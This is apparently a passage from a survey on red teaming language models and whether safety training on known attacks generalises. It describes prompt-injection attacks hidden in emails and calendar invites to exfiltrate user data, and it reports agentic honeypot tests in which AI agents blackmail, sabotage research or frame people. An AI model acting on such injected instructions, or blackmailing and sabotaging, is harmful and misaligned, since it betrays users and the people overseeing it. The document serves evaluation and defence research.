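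The datasheet restricts the transcripts to research and to building harmlessness classifiers. It names two further uses, developing automated red teaming and assessing ways to reduce harm. Under the datasheet, users should not train a more harmful model on the transcripts or treat them as a complete collection of possible harms or attacks. Ganguli and colleagues thought hard about whether to publish the data, which could also help someone build a harmful model. They consulted academics and people at three other companies before deciding that the benefits outweighed the risk.

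These notes permit both training and assessment, and they do not reserve any transcripts for testing. A developer could build a classifier from the transcripts, use it in a chatbot, and test the chatbot on the same transcripts without breaking any stated condition. The warning that the collection is incomplete concerns harms missing from the data, not reuse of the transcripts.

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) used Anthropic's data to train and test Meta's classifier of the same name, which screens what people send to a chatbot and what it answers. They took the opening messages from Anthropic's harmlessness conversations, generated new answers to them and had Meta's red team label the results. They randomly assigned three quarters of the 13,997 examples to training and the rest to testing, so the test examples were new to the classifier but came from the same source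 as the training examples. They also tested it on two public datasets from elsewhere, and those tests are better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar material.

The transcripts are part of a release that also includes Anthropic's preference data, known as the Helpful and Harmless dataset. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* audited that dataset and the 100 most influential papers that cite it. The audit found important gaps in the dataset's coverage, problems with how it defines harm, and poor-quality examples. In its experiments, training on the data also led models to behave less safely towards some demographic groups than others. If many developers train and test on the same dataset, they may all miss the same harms, and their tests will not reveal it.

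### Attacks and defences on one benchmark

By 2024 there were many automated attacks, but their inventors had tested them in too many different ways to compare the results. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) published 510 descriptions of harmful behaviour and a common procedure for testing whether an attack could make a model produce each one. They ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences.

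They also developed their own defence using adversarial training. During training, an attack program kept revising a pool of attacks to work against the current version of the model, and the model learned to refuse them. The program used a type of attack that searches for odd-looking strings of text to add to a harmful request.

To limit overfitting, HarmBench reserves 100 of its behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and developers of attacks and defences are not supposed to tune their methods on the test behaviours. This split covers the harmful requests but not the attack methods, and the attack that Mazeika and colleagues used in training was also one of the 18 in the test. Their model resisted that attack and closely related ones very well, but was much weaker against attacks that worked in other ways. The researchers reported results for each method, which showed a difference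 that an average might have hidden. A separate section covers later experiments that examine this pattern more directly.

A public benchmark can also become too easy. Safin-1, a 2026 model, failed on only 0.25% of HarmBench's behaviours when researchers put the requests to it. An automated attacker that adapted over several turns got harmful answers from the same model on 65% of the behaviours it tried. Both figures come from *ReSI*, the scheme for repeated safety training. Some of the difference arises because the adaptive attacker had many attempts at each behaviour, but a developer who looked only at the first figure would have found almost nothing to fix.

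### Automated loops since 2025

In December 2025, OpenAI described using the automated loop to protect the agent in its web browser, Atlas. The agent can read pages and emails and carry out tasks for the user, which exposes it to prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a page or email in the hope that the agent will follow them. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. Before settling on an attack, the attacker could test it in a simulation, see how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise it.

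OpenAI trained new versions of the agent on the successful attacks and used those attacks to improve the safeguards around it. OpenAI's attacker could see the agent's reasoning, which the company regarded as an advantage over outside attackers. OpenAI gave one example of an attack that worked before the update and that the agent detected afterwards, which shows only that one fix worked. The company has since used larger automated attackers. According to *ReSI*, OpenAI's GPT-Red system (2026) found prompt injection weaknesses in models up to and including GPT-5.5.

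#### How ReSI divides its data

The October 2026 paper on *ReSI* gives much more detail about measurement. Three attack programs work from the training portion of WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scores each answer from 1 to 5. An attack counts as successful only if the answer gets a 5, meaning that the attacked model fully complied with the harmful request.

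The system can turn these successes into training data in several ways. It can pair a harmful request with a similar-looking harmless one and give the model a suitable answer to each. It can train the model to criticise an answer and decide whether it is safe. Or it can use reinforcement learning to reward safe answers to harmful requests and full answers to harmless ones. Short trials compare combinations of attack program and training method, usually with 512 successful attacks from each program, and the best combinations go on to longer training.

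A new version replaces the old one only if it is safer on a validation set, data kept for choosing between versions. It must also stay within three percentage points of the original model in following instructions and in helping with innocent requests. The loop stops when no candidate qualifies. The researchers ran the loop on four models, which completed one to three successful rounds each.

The table shows how they divided the safety data.

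| Data | Use in training or in choosing a version | Use in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, training portion | Source of the attacks, with 128 requests kept out for validation | None |
| WildJailbreak, evaluation portion | None | 2,000 requests |
| HarmBench | None | 400 behaviours |
| H-CoT, attacks that target a model's written reasoning | 50 requests help choose a version if the model already resists most WildJailbreak attacks | 50 requests |
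| X-Teaming, an attacker that adapts during a conversation | None reported | 159 behaviours |

The system removes a training prompt if it exactly matches one reserved for testing, ignoring spaces at the beginning or end. A reworded copy would stay in the training data. This is a bigger concern for the WildJailbreak test, whose requests come from the same collection as the training data, than for tests from other sources.

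Success rates for H-CoT attacks fell from 72–100% before training to 0–18% afterwards. The main text presents this as resistance to attacks that the models had not seen in training. However, an appendix states that H-CoT requests in the final test had also been used to help choose between versions, and that the results are therefore "not independent held-out evidence".

A worked example in the paper shows how this happened with Qwen, one of the four models. The researchers had two versions from different points in the same training run. H-CoT attacks succeeded 2 times in 50 against one and 4 times in 50 against the other. They kept the version with 2 successes, which also did slightly better on WildJailbreak, and the final results list Qwen's H-CoT success rate as 4%. A difference of two successes could easily be chance, and choosing the lower of two noisy results tends to make the chosen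 version look better than it is.

X-Teaming provides better evidence because it wasn't one of the three attack programs that supplied training data, and it adapts to the model's answers, so every model faces fresh attacks. It tries up to 10 plans for each harmful behaviour, in conversations of up to seven turns. Its average success rate across the four models fell from 86% to 31%. The researchers also tested four leading models for comparison, and the lowest rate among those was 57%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna.

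The gains varied a good deal. Qwen's rate fell from 81% to 17%, while Safin-1's fell from 65% to 43%. The improvement on Qwen can't all be attributed to the full loop. One of the attack programs, MAGIC, is also a training method in which an attacker and a defender improve against each other, and MAGIC alone brought Qwen to the same 17%. ReSI did far better than MAGIC on the other two models where the researchers could try MAGIC.

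The same GPT-4o judge also picks out successful attacks for training and scores the final safety tests, including X-Teaming. If a model learns to write answers that are still harmful but that this judge rates below 5, it will appear safer in both training and testing. The leading models in the comparison were not trained with this judge through ReSI, so the comparison may somewhat favour the ReSI models. Each comparison also uses a single run, which the researchers say is not enough to establish statistical significance.

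## What a passed test proves after the model has been trained on it

*ReSI* trained on some attacks and used others only to choose between versions of a model. A test usually remains more reliable when it is used to choose between versions than when the model is trained on it.

### Choosing a model with a test and training on the test

Suppose a developer has many ideas for training a safe model, but only 10% of the resulting models are aligned, meaning they really pursue what the developer intends. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

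Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The test also mistakenly passes 90 of the 900 misaligned models. If the developer trains one model at a time, throws away each one that fails and stops at the first pass, the model it keeps has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. Since 18% of all models pass, the search takes five or six attempts on average.

Now suppose the developer trains the models on the test, penalising them for failing. If a small change to a misaligned model's weights can make it pass without making it aligned, the training algorithm will probably find that change. If it does, all 1,000 models pass but only 100 are aligned, so a pass leaves the chance of alignment at 10%. Unlike the 50%, this figure depends on which change the algorithm finds, and nobody can be sure of that.

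This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The test was informative about models the developer had made without regard to it. Discarding models that fail keeps the test informative, because it doesn't change any of the models.

Real developers fall somewhere between the two cases. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they look for the highest score rather than any pass. Selection also can't make up for starting with few aligned models. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to about 2%.

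In red teaming, the test is a list of known attacks, but what matters is whether the model resists attacks that aren't on the list. A model that has learned to refuse the listed attacks and little else is like a misaligned model that passes an alignment test.

#### When training on the test is still the better choice

The calculation assumes that training on the test leaves the share of aligned models at 10%. It might not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, separates the two things that training can change:

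odds(A | T) = odds(A) × P(T | A) / P(T | not A)

A means the model is aligned, and T means it passed the test. P(T | A) is the probability that an aligned model passes, and P(T | not A) is the probability that a misaligned one does. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how informative a pass is. Odds are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. In the example, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds after a pass are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or even odds.

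Training on a test tends to push the ratio towards 1, and at 1 a pass carries no information. But the training may also raise the prior odds that the model is aligned. The last two rows of the table use invented numbers.

| Use of the test | Share aligned before counting the result | Likelihood ratio | Share aligned among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard models that fail | 10% | 9 | 50% |
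| Train on it; models learn to circumvent it | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Train on it; most models really improve | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| Train on it; some improve and the test keeps some value | 25% | 3 | 50% |

Training on the test is sometimes the better choice, since it beats selection in the third row. It also saves developers from discarding expensive models. But developers can't tell from the test results whether they are in the second row or the third, because every model passes in both. To tell 10% from 60%, they need other evidence, such as attacks that played no part in the training.

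The ratio can fall below 1. If a test rewards a model for admitting fewer mistakes, an honest model with small faults would do worse than a dishonest model that admits nothing, so a pass would be a bad sign.

The 50% also assumes that training attempts are independent, which they are not. The ideas on a developer's list come from the same few people and resemble one another, so if one fails, the others probably have the same flaw. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. The results of one failed test and one later pass then cancel out, and the chance that the passing model is aligned is back to 10%. A developer who reports only the final pass therefore leaves out evidence that readers need.

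### Learning from the scores alone

Even without training on the test attacks, a developer can make a test less reliable by using its scores to choose which version to release. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions on 100 attacks each and releases the one that does best. If attacks succeed 5% of the time against every version and the results vary independently, there is a 53% chance that at least one version will show a rate of 1% or less, although it is no safer than the rest.

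Statisticians can correct for this if the developer fixed the list of versions in advance. The correction is much harder when each result influences what the developer tries next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem for machine learning in general, where researchers call the data they keep for testing a holdout set.

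Their experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a label set by the equivalent of a coin toss, so the true accuracy of any classifier was 50%. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in the training data, then kept only those that showed the same relationship in the holdout set. It combined 500 of the attributes it kept into a classifier and tested it on the same holdout set, where the measured accuracy was over 63%.

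With 10,000 random attributes, about 500 will pass both checks by luck, and each reflects a little of the random noise in that particular holdout set. The holdout set seemed to confirm every step because the analyst used it both to choose the attributes and to test the result. Something similar happens when a safety team tries many changes to its training method and keeps each one that lowers the attack success rate on the same fixed set of attacks.

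#### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to limit the damage, called Thresholdout. The analyst never sees the holdout set and can only query a program that has access to it, for example about a classifier's accuracy. The program computes the answer on both the training data and the holdout data. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the holdout figure is close to it. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the holdout figure with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering queries.

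With a threshold of 4 percentage points, this prevented the false result in the coin-toss experiment. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes really were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

A related method gives the analyst only yes-or-no answers about the holdout set. Ten such answers have at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, so they can lead to at most 1,024 different next steps. If each step would have a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result when fixed in advance, the overall chance of being misled is at most about one in a thousand. A developer who sees exact success rates, or a list of which attacks worked, learns far more than ten bits and has no such protection.

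In theory, the number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number of times that the analyst may overfit grows only with the square of its size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, treats this slower growth as a weakness. The experiment also used looser settings than the proof requires. For red teaming, the main restriction is that the proof assumes test items are drawn independently from one unchanging population, while human attackers copy one another and change their methods. No rule about reporting scores can help once the developer has the attacks and trains on them.

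### How much zero failures can prove

Even with entirely new attacks, finding no failures does not prove that there are none. Bertolino and Strigini argue in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that no software test can prove the absence of faults unless it tries every input. Such a result can still put an upper limit on how common failures are likely to be.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a statistical result from 1983 to red teaming. If each attack has probability p of succeeding and the attacks are independent, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. AdvBench, a widely used public set, contains 520 attacks. If all 520 fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174, because at that rate all of them would fail only 5% of the time. If 2,100 attempts all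 fail, the limit is 0.14%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of the limit.

Seeing no successes in 520 attempts may be reassuring for common failures and nearly useless for rare, catastrophic ones. If the true success rate were one in a thousand, 520 attempts would produce no successes 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take almost 3,000 attempts, or about 300,000 if the true rate were one in 100,000.

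The attempts also have to be independent, but sets of attacks often contain many variations on a few templates. If 520 prompts came in groups of 25 and results within each group had a modest correlation of 0.1, a standard correction would reduce them to the equivalent of about 153 independent prompts. The limit on the failure rate would then be around 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

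#### The population behind the bound

The 0.57% figure applies only to the kind of attack in the test. Suppose a model fails whenever a request is in Dutch, and the test contains almost no Dutch. A clean result would put no limit on how often the model fails for Dutch speakers. To conclude anything about those users, the tester must assume some connection between the tested attacks and real ones.

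Kaur compared the wording of two public attack sets with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The attack prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Most of the real messages came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how far the sets are from real attacks. Kaur says nobody can measure that without a large public collection of real attacks.

Training on the test attacks weakens the connection further, since it changes the model's behaviour on exactly those attacks.

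#### Evidence from a null result

Kaur also gives a formula for how much a null result should change someone's mind:

evidence in bits = n × |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

Here, n is the number of independent trials. Each trial produces a failure with probability q₁ if the model is unsafe and q₀ if it is acceptably safe. The fraction compares the model's chances of passing a trial in the two cases, and the vertical bars denote absolute value. One bit of evidence halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

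If a skilled team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt by the team gives 3.17 bits of evidence. It divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9 (a ratio of 0.1/0.9), as in the earlier example of the 90% test. If the prompts on a fixed list get harmful answers 0.1% of the time from an unsafe model and 0.05% from a safe one, the model would have to pass about 4,400 of them to give the same evidence.

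A high attack success rate is not enough to make a test informative. If the team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five null results together give 2.92 bits of evidence that a model is safe, less than a single null result from the team above. If it breaks 90% of both, a null result gives no evidence.

Training on the attacks changes q₁. In an invented example, not from Kaur's paper, a developer trains a model on the skilled team's attacks, and the team then repeats them. An unsafe model now fails under these attacks only 15% of the time, though it would still fail under others. A safe model still fails 10% of the time. A null result therefore provides |log₂(0.85/0.90)|, or about 0.08 bits, of evidence. It would lower a reader's probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 49%, whereas the same result before the training would have lowered it to 10%. About 38 independent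 null results would now be needed to provide as much evidence as one did before.

A success for the attackers would still be some evidence that the model is unsafe. It is 1.5 times as likely against an unsafe model as against a safe one, so it provides 0.58 bits of evidence, seven times as much as a null result. Re-running old attacks is therefore still worthwhile.

To use the formula, testers need a value for q₁, which Kaur suggests measuring on a positive control, a model they know to be unsafe. Laboratories often build such models, but almost none publish the results. If the control has not had the same safety training as the model under test, it will give the old figure of 90% when the right one is 15%, and the null result will look far stronger than it is. Evaluation awareness can cause the same error, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than the control did.

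Testers can also exaggerate n. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the reply to the last, has carried out only one trial. An independent repetition means starting again with a different person and no shared notes. Several rounds of a break-fix cycle with the same red team therefore amount to far fewer trials than prompts.

Kaur's rates are illustrative and were not measured from real red teams. Estimating q₀ is especially hard because it requires a model that everyone accepts is safe. The numbers are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for calculating how safe a particular model is.

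### Comparing success rates before and after training

Developers often report a change, such as a fall in the attack success rate after retraining, rather than a single result. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the probabilities behind the two rates be worth comparing, which rules out comparing the result of one attempt with the result of ten. Measurement validity requires that each rate be a good estimate of the corresponding probability.

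Using the same procedure both times does not guarantee that the results can be compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a team that tests a system on a benchmark and tests a new version on it months later, unaware that the developers have since added the benchmark to the training data. They conclude that the benchmark can no longer be used to compare the two versions. The first result reflected how the system handled requests of that kind, but the second partly reflects how well the new version learned those particular items.

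The number of attempts can also change without anyone noticing. A red teamer may try many times before something works, and the developer then saves the successful prompt and runs it once on the retrained model. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can work once and fail the next time. If a saved attack had a 20% chance of working each time, an unchanged model would resist it in four re-runs out of five. Some of the fall from 5% to 0.2% in the invented example near the start could arise this way.

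Repeating a request can greatly increase the chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues gave a small version of Llama 2 160 supposedly harmful requests, without any disguise or trick. They collected 50 answers to each, at a setting that makes answers unusually varied, and counted a request as successful if any answer was harmful. The success rate was 83%. Earlier researchers, using a different judge, had reported 31% from single answers to the same requests and 88% for the best of the 17 attack methods they tried.

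Many of those requests were not really harmful. The earlier researchers had counted ten requests about political activities as violations of OpenAI's policy, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. A developer who trained on such a list could lower the measured rate by making the model refuse harmless questions.

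#### Errors by the judge

The judge that decides which attacks succeeded will make mistakes, and these affect the measured rate:

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless answers that it counts as successes.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and a judge that classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, so the measured rate is 60%. For the second system, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. Such differences also occur in practice. Other researchers found that their judges often mistook a safe behaviour of one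 Claude model for a harmful one, but rarely made the same mistake with other models.

Two versions of one model can differ in the same way, because safety training changes how a model writes. Suppose the true success rate is 10% both before and after training, and the judge never flags a harmless answer. If the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers before training but only 60% of the more carefully worded ones afterwards, the measured rate falls from 9% to 6%. Training would then appear to have removed a third of the failures. To rule this out, people would have to check a sample of the judge's decisions separately for each version, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend for comparisons between systems.

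They exempt red teaming that aims only to find examples. One real example proves that a failure is possible, and a developer can start work on it without knowing how common it is.

### Removing faults and estimating reliability

Software engineers separated these two aims long before anyone red teamed chatbots. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, in which testers look for defects so that programmers can remove them, from operational testing, in which testers try to measure how reliable the program already is. In operational testing, they choose inputs at random with the same probabilities as in real use. Engineers call this distribution of inputs the operational profile.

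Debug testers choose inputs that they expect to cause trouble, so the share that fail need not reflect how often the program will fail for its users. A red team that breaks a chatbot in half its attempts may have found many serious problems, or a few problems that users would almost never meet.

Fixing what debug testers find doesn't always make a program much more reliable either. Frankl and colleagues divide a program's failures into regions, each a group of inputs that one fix would repair. In the simplest version of their model, the expected probability of failure after T tests, once programmers have fixed everything that came up, is

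Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ

where Σ means adding up over all the regions, qᵢ is the probability that an input in real use falls in region i, and dᵢ is the probability that a debug test does. (These q's are not the same as Kaur's.) For operational testing, qᵢ replaces dᵢ inside the brackets, because the tests follow real use. A fix is valuable in proportion to qᵢ, while the chance of making it depends on dᵢ.

If debug testers are good at finding regions that hardly matter in use, the team keeps finding and fixing failures but the program hardly improves. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare". Suppose a red team finds and fixes 100 failures that each affect one conversation in ten million, but misses one that affects one in a thousand. These fixes reduce the overall failure rate by only about 1%.

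Debug testing can also do better than operational testing. In another of their examples, a program has 20 failure regions. One causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000 uses, and debug testers are good at finding it. The other 19 each cause a failure in 1 of every 10,000 uses, and debug testers almost never find them.

| Tests run | Failure probability after debug testing | Failure probability after operational testing |
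|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 400 | 0.00226 | 0.00250 |
| About 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0007 |

Debug testing does better at first because it quickly finds the biggest problem. After that it finds little more, while operational testing slowly keeps finding others. The best method can therefore change during testing, but the testers won't know when, because that depends on failures they haven't found. For very rare failures, debug testing may be the only practical way to improve a program, since random inputs would hardly ever trigger them. But it cannot show that the program has become extremely reliable, and operational testing would require too many tests to show this in practice.

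#### How far the model fits AI

Frankl and colleagues assume that testers notice every failure, and that every fix repairs one whole region and creates no new failures. They admit that these assumptions are unrealistic even for ordinary programs. The assumptions fit chatbots even less well, because a programmer can often change one line of code, while retraining changes weights that affect many kinds of answer. Retraining may therefore repair only part of a region or introduce new failures elsewhere.

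They also measure a failure's importance only by how often it happens, although they note that engineers could apply the same analysis separately to failures of different severity. Red teaming would need that separation, because one set of usable instructions for a biological weapon matters more than thousands of rude replies.

The operational profile is harder to apply to a chatbot, because it includes deliberate attackers, who adapt. If two attacks work equally well and half of the attackers use each, training the model to resist the first would halve the number of successful attacks, but only until those using the first switched to the second.

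## Experiments on whether training against known failures carries over to new ones

A developer who trains a model on a red team's attacks hopes the model will learn something more general than how to handle those attacks. According to Kaur, no safety test can be relied on unless the model has done so, but only an experiment can show whether it has.

Such an experiment needs to test the trained model on both attacks that resemble its training data and unfamiliar ones, and compare it with a model that did not have the training. Attacks can be unfamiliar because different people wrote them, because they involve a new tool or setting, or because the attacker has adapted to what the model learned. Training can carry over to one of these kinds of unfamiliar attack and not to another.

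### Questions written to fool a model

One of the most carefully controlled experiments was on question answering rather than safety. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) had 741 paid online workers write questions about short Wikipedia passages. They randomly assigned some workers to try to fool one of two language models, BERT or ELECTRA, and paid them a 15-cent bonus for each question the model got wrong. The others wrote questions about the same passages with no model to fool.

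The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from the different groups, about 11,300 in the comparison below. The comparison shows results for RoBERTa, a third model that none of the workers had attacked. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly.

| Questions used for training | Correct on new questions that had fooled BERT | Correct on new ordinary questions |
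|---|---|---|
| Only questions that fooled BERT | 49.2% | 67.9% |
| A random selection of questions written to fool BERT, including failed attempts | 48.0% | 72.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 42.9% | 74.4% |

Training on successful trick questions raised RoBERTa's accuracy on similar questions by about 6 percentage points and lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones by about the same amount. Including the failed attempts preserved most of the gain and avoided most of the loss. For BERT and ELECTRA, training on both successful and failed attempts gave better results on both kinds of question than training on the successful ones alone. Red teams usually pass on only the attacks that worked, so these results are a reason to try training on the failed ones too, although the same may not be true of chatbots.

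Kaushik and colleagues also tested models on trick questions from an earlier study, which other people had written to fool other models. RoBERTa did 6 to 9 points better on these after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary questions. ELECTRA also did better, but the difference disappeared when the researchers added the same large set of older questions to both kinds of training data. On 12 further datasets, on subjects from trivia to biomedicine, models trained on trick questions usually did worse than those trained on ordinary ones.

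The training therefore carried over to trick questions written by other people, but not to a wide range of ordinary questions. The improvement on trick questions is encouraging for red teaming, since real attackers also look for inputs that cause trouble. But a researcher who tested the models only on trick questions would have missed the worse performance on ordinary ones. A chatbot with the same problem would resist more attacks but give ordinary users worse answers.

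This was a single round of data collection, but a break-fix cycle has many. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) examines what effect years of data collection would have. Since that would cost too much, the researchers ran many small rounds on the same few passages. They compared statements that workers wrote with no model to fool, to fool a fixed model, and to fool a changing model. The test statements were also about those passages. The design can therefore show whether repeated attacks make a model more reliable on familiar material, but any conclusion about new passages is an extrapolation.

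### Old and new attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind ran a more direct test of a safety fix on Gemini, its family of chat models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers prompt injection through instructions that an attacker hides in emails and calendar invitations. When the user asks for a summary, the attacker tries to get the model to follow those instructions and send back the user's passport number or other private data.

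Gemini 2.5's developers used automated attack programs to produce thousands of successful attacks, paired them with safe responses, and trained the model on the pairs. They kept some tools out of the training data to test the model on unfamiliar ones. For example, they trained it on attacks that used email but not on ones that used the calendar.

They first tested Gemini 2.5 with 1,799 prompts containing attacks that the programs had developed against the previous model, Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools, none of them in the training data. The attack success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5, which looks like strong evidence that the training carried over.

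The developers then used the programs to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives the success rate of each program's best attack and the number of queries to the model used to find it.

| Tool and attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email (in training), TAP | 99.8% (2,700 queries) | 53.6% (2,160) |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% (540) | 40.8% (1,560) |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% (12,519) | 4.2% (12,519) |
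| Calendar (not in training), TAP | 100% (4,320) | 94.6% (2,160) |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% (16,740) | 59.6% (12,480) |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% (125,188) | 0% (none succeeded) |

The success rate fell in every row, by an average of 47 percentage points. But an attacker with the best of these programs could still get the private data through the calendar almost every time. The developers say that if they had stopped after the first test, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. The 18% is a rate over a large set of prompts and the 94.6% is for the best attack found, so they are not strictly comparable. The 94.6% is still the better guide to what a determined attacker could do, since such an attacker would also keep only the best attack.

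Familiarity with the tool explains only part of the pattern. TAP's success rate fell by 46 points on email and 5 on the calendar, which would fit if the training had mostly taught the model about email. But the other two programs' success rates fell more on the calendar than on email. The type of attack seems to have mattered at least as much as the tool. Beam Search, which uses odd strings of text, almost stopped working, while the two programs that write ordinary sentences remained effective.

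The comparison with Gemini 2.0 doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a new and more capable model. The developers suspect that the added capability made the improvement smaller, since models that follow instructions well can be easier to attack with instructions. The same three programs also supplied attacks for both training and testing, and the developers say they can't quantify any protection against unknown kinds of attack.

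Defences that score well on fixed sets of attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. The Gemini team found this too when it tried the three attack programs against eight other defences for Gemini 2.0. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adapted attacks did at least as well as older attacks developed against the undefended model. In the other eight, the older attacks did better, perhaps because a defence can confuse an attack program without making the model any safer. Testers therefore need to use both adapted attacks and older ones.

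One of the eight defences was a warning in the model's instructions not to reveal private information. It reduced TAP's success rate on the calendar to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. In this test, the warning gave far more protection than the training. But it could stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to, and the developers think it may work less well against more complicated attacks.

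#### Time and effort as a measure

If a patient attacker nearly always succeeds eventually, it may be more useful to measure how long success takes. Meta's hourly figures for Llama 2 imply that the average time per successful prompt rose from about 33 minutes to more than two hours. That would deter people who are merely curious, but probably not a serious attacker with a week to spare.

The query counts for Gemini don't show that attacks consistently took more effort to find. Actor-Critic needed almost three times as many queries to find its best email attack as it had against Gemini 2.0, but TAP needed fewer. The counts are also hard to compare, because TAP's 2,160 queries on email led to an attack that worked about half the time, while its 2,700 queries against Gemini 2.0 led to one that nearly always worked. A fairer measure would be the number of queries needed to reach the same success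 rate on both models.

The time testers take to find a failure is also an imperfect measure. If a tester gives up after an hour, the time needed is unknown but longer than an hour, and leaving out such sessions makes the model look weaker than it is. The result also depends on the tester's skill and tools. A fix that doubles the time to the first failure does not necessarily halve the harm, because anyone who learns of a working attack can use it immediately.

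### Training Claude on ethical dilemmas

Anthropic's work on its Claude models provides the clearest example of training that improved a test result more than it improved the model. *Agentic misalignment* (2025) described harmful behaviour by AI agents in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an agent that is about to be shut down learns of an employee's affair and can use it for blackmail. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave.

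Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic tried to fix this. They think the problem arose because earlier safety training failed to carry over. Most of that training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. This had been enough while people mainly used the models for chatting, but it did not prepare them to act as agents that read email and make decisions on their own.

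The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three honeypot tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then trained it on different datasets and repeated the tests. Dataset sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training data | Size | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
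| Dilemmas like the test; the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas; the AI also explains its values | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

For the second row, Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, each giving an AI a strong goal that it could achieve unethically. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation. They were surprised by how little training on these transcripts helped, since every one showed the right behaviour in a situation very similar to the test.

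The researchers then improved the answers by giving the AI extra instructions while it generated them, for instance to be open about its uncertainty and respect society's rules. They deleted these instructions before training. The AI resisted temptation in both datasets, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often in the new one. Training on the new dataset reduced the rate to about 3%. The pattern was similar when the researchers cut several of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the difference was not due to size.

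The advice data was much less like the test, because the person had the dilemma and the AI had nothing to gain. In one transcript, a security specialist for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The AI discusses the risks but says that the grid's operators and managers should decide. Three million tokens of such conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. (The introduction to the post says that the rate fell to zero, but its later comparisons imply about 1%.)

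#### The broader test

Kutasov and colleagues report that training on dilemmas like the honeypots did not reduce misalignment on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. On an older version of the assessment, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of honeypot-like data.

Released models showed a similar difference. Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the honeypot-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training data it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. Opus 4.5 differs from Sonnet 4.5 in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

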